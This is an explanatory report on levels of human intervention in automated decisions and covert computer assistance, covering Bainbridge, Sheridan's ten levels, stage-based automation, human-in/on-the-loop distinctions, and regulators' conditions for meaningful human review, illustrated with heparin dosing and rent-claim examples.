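# Levels of human intervention in automated decisions, and covert computer assistance to human decision-makers

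## What human intervention and covert interaction mean

Human intervention in an automated decision is the part a person plays in a decision that a computer makes or prepares. A computer can also assist with a decision that a person makes, by advising, warning, rearranging the information on a screen, correcting a slip or taking over some of the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) discussed the two together in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial control. She called the computer's part in human decisions "covert" human-computer interaction, a term she took from the engineer William Rouse.

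Suppose a hospital computer works out a dose of heparin, a blood thinner, from the patient's weight and latest clotting test, and sets the pump that delivers it. How much say a doctor has depends on the design: the pump might wait for her signature, start unless she objects within ten minutes, start at once and notify her, or run without involving her at all. These are levels of human intervention, on a scale that runs from a person deciding everything to a person having no part in the decision. The same scale, described by how much the computer does, is the level of automation. When the doctor rejects or changes the computer's dose, she overrides it.

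The doctor might instead write the dose and have the computer check it against the patient's weight, kidney function and other drugs. The computer might show nothing, display a warning, propose another dose, or hold the drug back until a pharmacist confirms the order. A system that informs, advises or checks the person who makes the decision is a decision aid. The hold is an interlock, a device or rule that prevents an action until some condition is met.

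The patient may well receive the same dose whether the computer or the doctor sets it, but the typical mistakes differ. If the computer sets the dose, the doctor may fail to correct a wrong one. If the doctor sets it, a mistaken warning can lead her to change a correct dose, or she can take the absence of a warning as approval of a wrong one. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's output or lack of output despite contrary evidence, can cause any of these mistakes.

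### Plants, cockpits and telephone exchanges around 1980

Bainbridge wrote mainly about the process industries, where a plant runs continuously and operators watch it from a control room. Computers might handle normal running and shut-down while people handled start-up and anything abnormal. Her central irony was that a more advanced control system may make the human operator more crucial, because the operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate.

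In 1979 the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States had a serious accident. Operator errors were found to have helped cause it, so managers, designers and regulators called for systems without operators. Strauch's 2017 retrospective, *Ironies of Automation*, which reuses Bainbridge's title, places her paper among the works that explained why this would make things worse. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, writes that researchers had previously tended to model the operator as one more predictable component: a servomechanism, a sequential data processor or, in Rouse's own earlier phrase, a "suboptimal smoother" of raw data.

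In aviation, the pressure to automate came from cheap microprocessors, safety concerns and fuel costs. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a report for NASA, noted that investigators attributed more than half of aircraft accidents to human error. They also cited an analysis of one large US airline in which a 3% saving in fuel could raise profits by 23%. It had become technically possible to automate almost any cockpit function, so they asked whether a given function should be automated. They assumed a crew would stay on board because they thought the public and politicians would not accept an airliner without one.

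Electronic telephone exchanges, by contrast, failed rarely and usually recovered faster than a person could respond. A technician who did have time to respond would be out of practice. Much the same was true of an autopilot during an automatic landing. So at about the same time, engineers in several industries faced the design problem of what to do with a person in a system that mostly ran without one.

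### Giving each task to whichever does it better

The textbook answer was the "Fitts list", named after the American psychologist Paul Fitts, who published a well-known version in 1951. The designer lists what people do better and what machines do better, then assigns each task accordingly. For the heparin dose, the computer would do the arithmetic and the doctor would judge whether the patient looks ill.

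Actual practice was often cruder. In *Specification of Adaptive Aiding Systems*, a report for the US Navy, Andes and Rouse (1992) describe the typical approach as computerising everything that can be computerised and making the rest as easy as possible for people. Bainbridge's complaint about the operator's "arbitrary collection of tasks" applies more to this approach than to the Fitts list, which is at least based on what people are good at.

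Still, she thought the list was no longer sufficient, citing Rouse as well as Wiener and Curry, because it does not consider how the person and the computer will work together or how to keep the person effective by supporting their skill and motivation. Taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. A doctor who never works out a heparin dose will probably get worse at spotting a wrong one, and a list that compares present abilities does not account for this decline.

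One item on the list illustrates the first objection. Such lists include "graceful degradation" among human strengths, meaning that people's performance under strain declines gradually instead of collapsing. In a machine that a person has to supervise, the same quality is a hazard. Wiener and Curry describe a Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic when its autopilot disengaged so gently that the plane was in a steep spiral before the crew acted. The plane lost 30,000 feet. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

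An accident in March 1979 illustrates a related problem. A Nord 262, a twin-engine propeller aircraft, carried a device that senses a loss of engine power on take-off and turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the airflow. It was meant to keep a startled crew from shutting down the wrong engine. Shortly after take-off from Los Angeles, a broken hydraulic hose triggered the device on the right engine, which had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left engine, the one still driving the aircraft, and the ditching in the Pacific was fatal. Assigning this task to a machine looks reasonable on any Fitts list, since a sensor reacts faster than a pilot, but the machine's error affected the crew's next decision. One accident is little evidence of how often this happens, and Wiener and Curry also saw benefits in such devices. They credited the ground proximity warning system, an alarm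 for aircraft flying too close to terrain, with a dramatic fall in terrain strikes, despite its frequent false alarms.

They dismissed the comparison of man and machine as a cliché from the early days of ergonomics. Instead, they asked when a person should be part of the control loop, and how much including or excluding that person would detract from the system's goals. They pictured a flight as nested loops. In the innermost loop, an automatic damper controls a fast side-to-side oscillation that is usually too quick for a pilot. Steering is further out, followed by navigation. The outermost loop contains occasional decisions, such as which airport to divert to, where they expected the pilot to keep the final choice even in a highly automated aircraft. The arguments were about the middle loops, above all about landing in poor visibility. Some engineers wanted the autopilot to fly all the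 way to the runway with the pilots' hands off the controls, while others wanted a display in the pilot's line of sight so that the pilot could fly the approach. A table of relative strengths cannot settle that disagreement, because much depends on how well one party can take over from the other at the last moment.

Rouse kept the comparison between user and computer but made it case by case. According to *Adaptive Human-Computer Interfaces* (Norcio and Stanley, 1988), a survey for the US Naval Research Laboratory, he proposed giving a task to whichever has the better resources for it, given the situation, the individual user and the system's capabilities. This avoids the rigidity of a fixed list, but it may not address Bainbridge's worry about skill, since a computer that steps in whenever it has the better resources could leave the person just as short of practice.

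### Intervention in both directions

Bainbridge expected people to stay in automated systems because automating some modes of operation costs more than the product justifies, and because the public will not accept some high-risk systems with no human in them. She reasoned that designers therefore need better methods of collaboration between human and computer.

She then briefly described the two directions. She wrote that W. J. Dellner's 1981 chapter on the user's role in fault detection and recovery "lists the possible levels of human intervention in automated decision making", but she did not reproduce the levels. Her own paper would address "computer intervention in human decision making", which included "instructing or advising the operator", "mitigating his errors", "providing sophisticated displays", and assistance "when task loads are high". She said that Rouse calls these "'covert'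 human-computer interaction".

Wiener and Curry had drawn a similar contrast three years earlier between automated control, where the operator monitors the computer, and automated monitoring, such as an alarm, where the computer monitors the operator. They treated the two as independent dimensions, so a cockpit could have a lot of one and little of the other. They labelled the manual end of their diagram with high workload and fatigue, and the automatic end with boredom, complacency and erosion of competence. Bainbridge's version gives the computer a wider role, which includes advice, displays and practical help as well as monitoring.

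The two directions are not cleanly separate, and the place where they run together is help under pressure. Task load is the amount of work that arrives, and workload is the effort it costs the person. A computer can reduce workload, Bainbridge noted, either by simplifying the operator's decisions or by taking over some of them, and a computer that has taken over a decision is simply automation. Andes and Rouse give a usable way of marking the steps:

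| Method | What the computer does | Who acts | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Makes the task easier | The user | Filtering or smoothing a display |
| Partitioning | Performs part of the task | User and computer | Highlighting cautions and alarms |
| Allocation | Performs the whole task | The computer | An autopilot |

They concede that the boundaries are not sharp. Once the computer does the whole task, it makes sense to ask how much say the person still has over it, which is again a question about levels of human intervention.

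For a particular design, it helps to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the heparin starts anyway, the computer is making the decision and the doctor may intervene. If nothing starts until she orders it, she is making the decision with the computer's help. This test can mislead in the common case where a doctor signs every proposed dose without reading it, because she is then only formally the decision-maker. Anyone judging the arrangement would want to know how often she changes a dose and whether she changes the right ones.

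### What "covert" does and does not mean

Rouse used the term "covert interaction" in a 1981 article in *Computing Surveys* on human-computer interaction in the control of dynamic systems. This report takes its meaning secondhand from Bainbridge, who lists examples but does not formally define it. She uses it for a computer's intervention in a person's decision making, in the forms she lists. She does not say what would count as "overt" interaction, the counterpart the term suggests.

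Bainbridge's examples of covert assistance are visible to the operator, so "covert" in its everyday sense of "secret" describes them poorly. An operator has to see advice to follow it, and a display is in plain view. Bainbridge also repeats a point from a 1977 study by Enstrom and Rouse, that the human must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise the two will suffer the same confusion as a human team with no clear division of responsibility. Rouse is therefore very unlikely to have meant that the computer's help should be hidden from operators. One guess is that he chose the word because the person still appears to be the one deciding, while the computer's contribution is inside the instruments.

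"Undisclosed assistance" here means assistance that the person does not know about. If the hospital's software reduces the doctor's dose to a safe maximum without telling her, that is both undisclosed assistance and covert interaction in Rouse's sense. A large red warning across her screen is also covert interaction in Rouse's sense, but she can see it. Ethical and practical objections to hidden help apply to the reduced dose but not to the warning.

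Explicit and implicit communication are easily confused with the terms above. They describe how the person and the computer each find out what the other is doing. Greenstein and Revesman (1986), in *Two Simulation Studies Investigating Means of Human-Computer Communication for Dynamic Task Allocation*, studied communication from the person to the computer. They compared explicit communication with an implicit condition, in which the computer learned of the person's planned actions through a model of that person's strategy.

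Andes and Rouse describe a trade-off between explicit and implicit communication. Explicit messages leave little room for misunderstanding, but the effort they take can outweigh the benefit of the aid. Implicit communication saves that effort but creates uncertainty. With a perfect model of the user, explicit messages would be unnecessary. As the model's predictions get worse, some tasks go undone because each party assumes the other will do them, and others get done twice. Past a certain level of uncertainty, fully explicit communication is best. The distinction between explicit and implicit communication is different from the one between overt and covert interaction. The red warning is an explicit message, but it is still an intervention in the doctor's decision.

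### From a list to a design

Bainbridge lists what a computer might do for an operator but does not explain how the computer would determine when to do it. She noticed this gap when discussing Rouse's suggestion that a computer might identify which kind of skill an operator was using and change the displays to suit, remarking in brackets that he did not say how.

Rouse, Geddes and Curry (the Curry of the NASA report) gave a fuller answer in *An Architecture for Intelligent Interfaces* (1988). They proposed a support system for operators of complex systems. Its three main functions were information management, error monitoring and adaptive aiding, which is assistance that a computer starts, stops or changes according to the person's state or the situation. These correspond fairly closely to Bainbridge's displays, mitigation of errors and help under high task load. Advice is not a separate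 function, and could presumably come through any of the three.

A model of the operator links the functions. It combines algorithmic and symbolic methods to assess and predict the operator's activities, awareness, intentions, resources and performance. For example, a pilot might start to descend earlier than planned. If he intends to divert to a nearer airport, the descent is correct, and the computer should display information about that airport. If he has misread his altitude, the descent is an error and he needs a warning. If he knows that he should level off but is busy with a failing engine, the best help may be to take over one of his tasks. The aircraft moves the same way in all three cases, so the computer can choose the appropriate help only by estimating what the pilot intends, what he is aware of and how much attention he has to spare.

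In Andes and Rouse's general description of the model-based approach, the model predicts what the user will do. When the user behaves differently, the system first watches more closely and eventually adapts. The approach is weakest when work leaves the person a lot of discretion, because computers infer intentions from actions less accurately when tasks are less structured. Andes and Rouse, drawing on earlier work by Rouse, Geddes and Curry, warn that this may limit the whole approach. This is a problem because the operator's discretion was a large part of the case for keeping a human involved.

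The 1988 proposal was a conceptual design in block diagrams that left several hard questions open. The US Air Force had already begun developing a related system in the early 1980s, the "Pilot's Associate", to manage information and automation around the pilot. Miller and Dorneich (2006) count more than 15 major programmes in at least five countries that later used such associate technology, and conservatively estimate their combined cost at 240 million US dollars.

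Spending on that scale shows that sponsors believed in the idea, not that operators benefited. Andes and Rouse, who favoured adaptive aiding and thought that experiments had proved its value, wrote in 1992 that most aiding systems had been unsuccessful, either never entering service or going unused once they did. They blamed rigid design. They also asked designers to specify aiding for a fighter mission. Even with a shared framework, each designer was highly consistent but the group was substantially divided over what to specify and what information to base it on.

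Users may have their own reasons for resisting. Norcio and Stanley list the feeling of losing control among the drawbacks of adaptive interfaces, and cite other researchers' warning that people may disguise their goals and preferences from a system that models them. An operator who hides his intentions withholds the evidence that a design like the 1988 one depends on. The suggested remedy was to let users inspect a readable version of the model and switch the modelling off.

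## Choosing how far a person intervenes in each part of a decision

The list of levels that designers came to use was slightly older than Dellner's. It came from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on how people control vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed from a distance. Divers were reaching depths at which the work became too dangerous, and nobody could build a robot that would do one-off jobs there by itself, so engineers had to split the work between a computer and an operator at the surface. In one system of the period, the operator taught an arm to unscrew a nut, started the routine with a button, and could take over again by pulling on the control stick.

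Most people at the time thought of a system as either automated or not. Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels to counter that notion, according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan's later textbook. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a report on US air traffic control, reprints the ten levels in a wording that Sheridan gave them in 1987. In paraphrase, with what each level leaves to the person:

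| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting it or not, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Stopping it in time |
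| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Dealing with the result |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Reading what it reports |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

Up to level 4, a person has to carry out the decision. The computer can still have a lot of influence, since a doctor who picks from three heparin doses at level 3 may never think of a fourth. At level 5, the computer carries out the decision if she approves it. At level 6, it goes ahead unless she objects. From level 7 on, she can only find out afterwards. At level 8 she has to ask, and at level 9 the computer controls whether she finds out at all.

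The National Research Council comments that at level 7 the operator cannot influence the decision, though she may want to know of it because it affects something else she is doing. With heparin, this understates the doctor's control. The infusion runs for hours, so a doctor who reads the message can stop the pump, and there is an antidote. If the computer had transferred money to a stranger, the message would probably come too late. A person's control at level 7 therefore depends on two things the scale leaves out, how long the action takes and whether anyone can undo it.

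It also mixes up autonomy and authority, which Sarter and Woods, two researchers on cockpit automation whom the Council cites, treat as separate. Autonomy is how much the automation does by itself once switched on. Authority is its power to do things that the operator cannot override. The Airbus A320 has a protection system that keeps the aircraft within safe flight limits, and its pilots can override it only by turning off certain flight control computers. The Boeing 777 has a similar system, but its limits are "soft", meaning the crew can push past them. Both aircraft are heavily automated, but the 777's automation has less authority.

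This supports the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's objection that, on a single scale, more automation has to mean less human control, whereas a designer might want plenty of both. An automatic camera sets focus and exposure but still leaves the photographer to choose the picture. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. They continued to do so. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, included a table of levels in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors design standard.

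### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Outside engineering, people more often ask whether there is a "human in the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) complain that the phrase covers very different arrangements. Computer scientists use it for a person who labels examples while a system learns, and also for a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux propose defining such terms by what the person causes.

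A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. Her role is constitutive, like a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces a decision by default but she can prevent, change or override it. Her role is then corrective, like a switch. A required signature therefore puts someone in the loop, even if signing has become routine. On Sheridan's scale, the step from level 5, where the person must approve, to level 6, where she has a limited time to veto, changes her role from constitutive to corrective, although it is numbered like any other step.

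Someone out of the loop can do neither. Psychologists also use "out of the loop" for an operator who has lost track of a process while a computer ran it, and who takes over badly as a result. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and reduce this problem. A night-shift operator with a working stop button is on the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, but if he hasn't looked at the screen for an hour, he is out of the loop in the psychologists' sense.

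Baum and Laux also divide corrective roles by when the person acts. In a synchronous role, she can watch and intervene before a decision takes effect, which includes reviewing a day's decisions in one batch before releasing them. In an asynchronous role, she can go through the logs afterwards and change how the system handles later cases. In an anticipatory role, she can set limits in advance and revise them in light of what happens. Their example of an anticipatory role involves a car's automatic emergency brake, which works too fast for any driver to correct, though someone can still adjust its sensitivity. They expect setting limits in advance to remain possible for AI systems that act too fast or too often for anyone to watch each action.

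A driver can be in several of these positions at once. If the car requires her confirmation before each lane change, she is in the loop for lane changes. If it also reroutes around traffic unless she objects, she is on the loop for the route. Whether a human is in the loop can therefore be answered only for a specific decision.

A second distinction concerns where the person's judgement comes from. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement by independent means, and they admit that the answer is a matter of degree. A judge who sees a computed risk score can still reason from the case itself, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay could not form the same judgement without it. Their most worrying case is a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and, after long use, has come to judge which patients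 are in danger by criteria that resemble the system's. She can still overrule it, but she has lost some of the independence that made her supervision useful.

The gate and the switch are an improvement on the loops, but they should come with a warning about defaults. Requiring approval is safer only where delay is safe, because nothing happens until a person approves it. A patient waiting for someone to sign off on heparin has an untreated clot, and a claimant waiting for someone to sign off on a benefit has no money.

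### A separate level for each stage

The Council gives two easy cases: most people would want a washing machine at level 7 or higher and a baby-sitting robot at level 1 or 2. Harder cases usually contain several tasks that call for different answers. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a decision into four stages and set a level for each:

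1. gathering information;
2. analysing it;
3. deciding what to do;
4. acting.

For the heparin dose, gathering means fetching the patient's weight and clotting test, and analysing means predicting how the patient's blood will respond. The computer could do both without help while the doctor chooses the dose at level 4 and sets the pump herself. The design then has a profile of four levels, one for each stage, instead of a single number. Sheridan's ten steps describe deciding and acting, so a designer has to interpret "level" more loosely for gathering and analysing. At a low level of gathering, the computer might show every reading, while at a high level it might leave out readings that a program rates as irrelevant.

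An experiment with pilots shows why it may matter which parts of a task a person controls. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared full manual control, full automation, and a partial arrangement in which a computer found and identified the target while the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Tracking error was greatest under manual control, but pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under the partial arrangement than under full automation. The researchers concluded that pilots should keep the final release on grounds of performance alone. The experiment tested one partial arrangement on one set of tasks, so it can hardly settle which parts a person should control in a different job.

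Parasuraman and colleagues also give a procedure for choosing the levels. The designer proposes a level for each stage and then asks how the person will perform under it. There are four of these primary criteria:

- **Mental workload:** how much effort the remaining work takes.
- **Situation awareness:** whether the person still knows what is going on.
- **Complacency:** whether she stops checking.
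- **Skill degradation:** whether she gets worse at the work the computer now does.

The designer revises any levels that do badly, then applies the secondary criteria, which include the reliability of the automation, the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and how easily the parts fit together. The designer may then have to change the level again and repeat the checks.

Human performance comes first among the criteria because, they say, automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. They call the framework an objective basis for the choice, which seems generous because the criteria have no weights. If a higher level of automation reduces workload but also erodes skill, someone still has to decide which matters more.

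### Working a benefit claim through the procedure

Suppose a city office handles claims for help with rent. One caseworker has seven hours a day to deal with sixty claims, or seven minutes for each. The office answers within a day and can correct a mistake the following week with a back payment. These numbers are invented, and another designer could defend different levels of human intervention from the ones that follow.

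In a first proposal, the computer fetches payroll and tenancy records, works out the entitlement and suggests an award or a refusal. The caseworker approves each suggestion, which is level 5, and the computer then pays the award or sends a letter.

The obvious problem is workload, since seven minutes may be enough to read a suggestion but is probably not enough to find out what is wrong with it. Someone who approves sixty in a row also has a strong incentive to stop checking. If forty-five of the sixty are awards, the office could let the computer make those at level 7, leaving the caseworker fifteen refusals a day and twenty-eight minutes for each. The office would accept some risk of overpaying people so that the caseworker could examine refusals more closely.

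That change creates a new problem with skill, because a caseworker who sees only proposed refusals loses her feel for ordinary claims. The office might give her a few ordinary claims each day to decide without the computer's help. Her situation awareness also needs protecting. If the computer fetches the records, she may not realise that a payroll file is two months old unless the date appears next to the income.

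The secondary criteria come next. Suppose the computer finds the wrong income for 2% of claims, which is 1.2 a day, or six in a five-day week. If the office can repay people the following week, these errors are a nuisance and a reason to improve how records are matched.

Now suppose that a refusal leads the landlord to evict the claimant. A back payment would not return the flat, so the same six errors would be much more serious. For refusals, the office could lower the decision to level 2, where the computer lists the possible outcomes without recommending one, and have a second person release the letter. It could also ask the claimant to check the records before anyone relies on them. Or it could keep paying until an appeal is over. This would make the error reversible again without changing the levels, and may protect claimants better than a more careful approval would.

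Short deadlines also limit how a person can intervene. Suppose the office also makes emergency payments by instant transfer, and someone changed a claimant's bank details an hour ago. The money will leave in ten seconds, and the office will not get it back. A ten-second veto would nominally be level 6, but the caseworker would not have time even to open the file. Requiring her approval, at level 5, would hold up every emergency payment until she reviewed it. It seems better to let the computer hold suspicious payments automatically and send the rest, and have her decide on the held ones the same day. She would still influence what happens in those ten seconds, because she would have helped to set the rule for what counts as suspicious.

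| Stage | A day, error correctable | A day, error irreversible | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | 7, with dates of records shown | 7, and the claimant checks the records | 7 |
| Analysing | 7, with the working shown | 7, and the caseworker recalculates refusals | 7 |
| Deciding | Awards 7, refusals 5 | Awards 7, refusals 2 | Hold 7, final decision 4 within the day |
| Acting | 7 | Awards 7, refusals 5 with a second person | Hold 7, release of a held payment 5 |

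The ten-second column works only because the caseworker can reverse the computer's action. Where no reversible action exists, Bainbridge argued that a failure that develops within a few seconds and without warning requires a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. Where several minutes are available, an operator can work out what is happening and shut the process down by hand. In between, thoroughly practised manual responses may "buy time". For the rent office, not building the process would mean refusing instant transfers to a recently changed account.

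One weakness of the table is that it presents the four stages as if they were separate. Suppose the computer fetches the payroll record of someone with the same name. The caseworker may then study the case for twenty-eight minutes, reason well, and still refuse the wrong person. The roboticist Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues object to levels on these grounds. They argue that people and machines depend on each other throughout a task, and that designers should ask whether each can observe, predict and direct what the other does. In the rent office, this would mean showing the employer and date of birth beside the income, and letting the caseworker tell the computer to fetch another record. Neither change would alter any level in the table, but both might do more to prevent the mistake than moving a refusal from level 5 to level 2.

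### What the person can do when she intervenes

Sheridan's scale mostly gives the person a choice between yes and no. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes what else the person could do. He uses "intervention" narrowly to mean a temporary change that lasts for a set time or a single case, after which the automation resumes.

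One of his examples is the brake assistant in trucks, which can brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front. Some drivers switch it off where cars are likely to do this, then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspends the assistant for a fixed time, and signals when it is back on, would solve this problem. An emergency stop is a poor substitute because restarting can be slow and costly, so people avoid using it.

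Herrmann orders interventions by the mental effort they take, and gives two versions, for processes that run continuously and for decisions on cases:

| Level | Continuous process | Decision on a case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause automatic parking while children pass | Hold an order of goods until a storm is over |
| 2 | Take the wheel through a construction site | Enter the special requirements of an emergency |
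| 3 | Lower the speed along a scenic stretch | Enter a rule that takes certain goods off the priority list |
| 4 | Raise an alarm threshold to see whether a needless alarm stops | Avoid a route to see whether rush-hour transport gets faster |
| 5 | Cut back the watering system for some days | Delay a type of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Delay several appliances at home until the sun returns | Hold an order for a court ruling although other deliveries depend on it |

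The effort rises because the person has to plan further ahead and wait longer to see the effect. Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan actions and did not test them. They can be hard to tell apart. For example, he puts the short command "slow down" at level 2 and driving slowly past scenery at level 3. The table is probably most useful as a checklist. A rent office that went through it might notice that its caseworker can reject a suggestion but cannot correct the income and have the computer try again.

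Herrmann also distinguishes intervention from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. A caseworker who rejects the same kind of fraud warning every week is doing by hand what a better rule would do. His example is a system that wrongly suspects nearly everyone with dual citizenship. Correcting these suspicions one at a time would leave the cause in place, so systems should record interventions, and someone should look for patterns in the records.

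In 2025, Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed five levels for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. The levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver responds only when the agent stops to ask, for instance before a risky step. By Baum and Laux's definitions, an approver is in the loop for the risky steps and at best on the loop for the others. Whoever decides which steps count as risky then has most of the control.

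### Whether a level predicts anything

All these schemes describe arrangements of people and computers, but designers also want to know how well people will work at level 5 compared with level 7 before they build either. Sheridan points out in his textbook that the 1978 report was never meant to guide design. Later researchers hoped levels could guide it, and they have disagreed about whether they can.

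David Kaber, who had helped develop one of the later sets of levels, opened a journal issue on the subject by defending the approach. The most hostile reply was Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. In years of realistic simulator studies of process control, they had found such models of little use in predicting how operators performed. A trade magazine covered the debate under the headline *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

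According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber concedes that experiments on levels have given inconsistent results and that research should move from artificial tasks to real workplace problems. He defends levels as handy for designers and the best that researchers have to offer, and would not discard them without a replacement. He wants finer-grained models that might predict better. He also cites the levels of driving automation published by SAE, an engineers' society, and used by the car industry, as a sign that practitioners find such schemes useful.

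The critics' main complaint is about missing data. To read a design off a table of levels, a designer needs to know how people perform at each level on that kind of work. They quote a warning from 1985 that such data did not exist and "probably never will", and think it has held up. A 2014 review by Onnasch and colleagues had pooled 18 experiments and found trends across them, but only four of the 18 included anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four and added an experiment of their own. They then listed how routine performance on the main task varied with the degree of automation, using a correlation that runs from −1 (more automation, worse performance) to 1 (more automation, better performance):

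| Participants | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Military personnel, outside their own speciality | −0.82 |
| Active-duty military personnel, on a futuristic task | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 |
| Licensed nuclear plant operators | 0 |

A designer could not base a forecast on that column, but it does not show that levels make no difference. The method counted only statistically significant differences, so a zero may mean that an experiment was too small to detect an effect. When a study compares only two or three levels, the correlation can take only a few values, most of them extreme. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the method. Their own experiment, then unpublished, also found that nuclear operators had better situation awareness as the automation of procedures increased, which is the reverse of the usual fear. They allow that levels may predict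 performance reasonably well on simple tasks that students learn in a few hours.

The evidence from practice against fixed levels of automation is patchier but harder to dismiss. A US aviation working group reported in 2013 that several airlines had begun with rigid definitions of levels for their pilots and then dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other parts on and off independently, and the combinations cannot be ranked in a single order. Those airlines now let pilots choose whatever combination suits the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found levels useful, and nobody said yes. This is weak evidence, though his technical group had spent five or six meetings on the idea. The SAE scale also leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in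 the driving it is supposed to classify.

The critics also list questions that choosing a level would not answer, drawn from their work on highly automated nuclear plants. One is whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with a single system that communicates on behalf of them all. Another is whether one crew member should handle that communication or the whole crew should hear it.

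Kaber's plea to wait for a replacement is the weakest part of his case, at least as his critics report it, because a forecast that is often wrong is unsafe to use even when there is no better one. He is more convincing when he calls levels handy. The rent office needed to record that refusals wait for a person and awards do not, and a level for each stage does this in a few words that a caseworker, a programmer and an auditor can all check. The office would have to test the arrangement with the caseworker to find out how well she does with twenty-eight minutes and no recommendation.

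## Making sure the person is able to intervene

Having twenty-eight minutes for each refusal may not help the caseworker if her file contains only what the computer already used, or if her manager complains whenever she changes an outcome. Regulators have tried to list what a reviewer needs. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, takes four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024): a way to override the system, the relevant information, the agency to use both, and intentions that fit the role. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a shorter guide from Spain's data protection authority, adds training and time.

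It makes sense for a designer to check first whether the person has enough time, then whether they have the information, the competence, the authority to change the outcome, and freedom from pressure to agree. Before anything is built, the designer can use simple arithmetic to rule out an arrangement that allows too little time, but pressure to agree may become visible only after people have worked under it for months.

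### Time, information and competence

Dividing a reviewer's working hours by the number of decisions gives the time available for each one. The AEPD gives the example of a qualified reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day. Over eight hours, that is about 21 pages a minute. The time a review takes also depends on the question the reviewer must answer. The EDPS contrasts confirming that a photograph shows someone driving with judging whether it shows a traffic offence. The review must also happen soon enough to help the person affected. If a computer wrongly turns a passenger away at the gate, that means before the flight leaves.

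People also need time to understand the situation before they intervene. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over an automated plant because of an alarm has to act without that preparation. If reviewers are short of time, the logs should show that they spend about as long on hard cases as on easy ones, or that the number of reviews matches the daily quota suspiciously well.

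The reviewer also needs information that the computer did not have or did not understand. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, gives the example of an algorithm that suspects fraud because a misplaced comma has made an amount enormous. An empty address field may also look suspicious until someone learns that the claimant's address is protected. To correct such mistakes, a reviewer has to see the original entry, not just a risk score of 0.5, and she may have to ring the claimant.

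Explanations of how a system works only partly fill this gap. The EDPS points out that they tend to cover routine cases, whereas a person is most useful in the cases the system handles badly. A reviewer who can give no reason for agreeing with the system except the score itself probably lacks information.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft suggests checking competence by asking whether the reviewer could make the decision without the algorithm. She could be tested by deciding several cases before seeing its output. She also needs to know which inputs matter most and how often the system is wrong. Judging an algorithm can be harder than making the decision, so the draft suggests that subject specialists might work in a team with colleagues who understand the system. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers used a tool that estimates the risk of severe partner violence. According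 to the EDPS, they often had too little training to interpret its scores and sometimes followed them uncritically.

Operators also lose skills they don't practise. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators might be told to call a supervisor when something goes wrong, but a supervisor who hasn't practised either will not be much better at taking over. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator where that idea is "laughable". The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. A lack of training is also likely to go unnoticed in these systems, because operators rarely have to use their skills.

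### Authority, and pressure to agree

A reviewer may know that an outcome is wrong and still be unable to change it. In one AEPD example, a report on a prisoner's parole request includes a computed risk of reoffending. A prison officer has no power to change the prediction or the judge's decision that draws on it. In an example from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a manager sees at once that a monitoring system has linked a warning to the wrong employee, but no one has told him how to make changes in the system. A designer can detect both problems by having someone watch a reviewer try to change a decision.

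Committees can also lack authority. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in the UK, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

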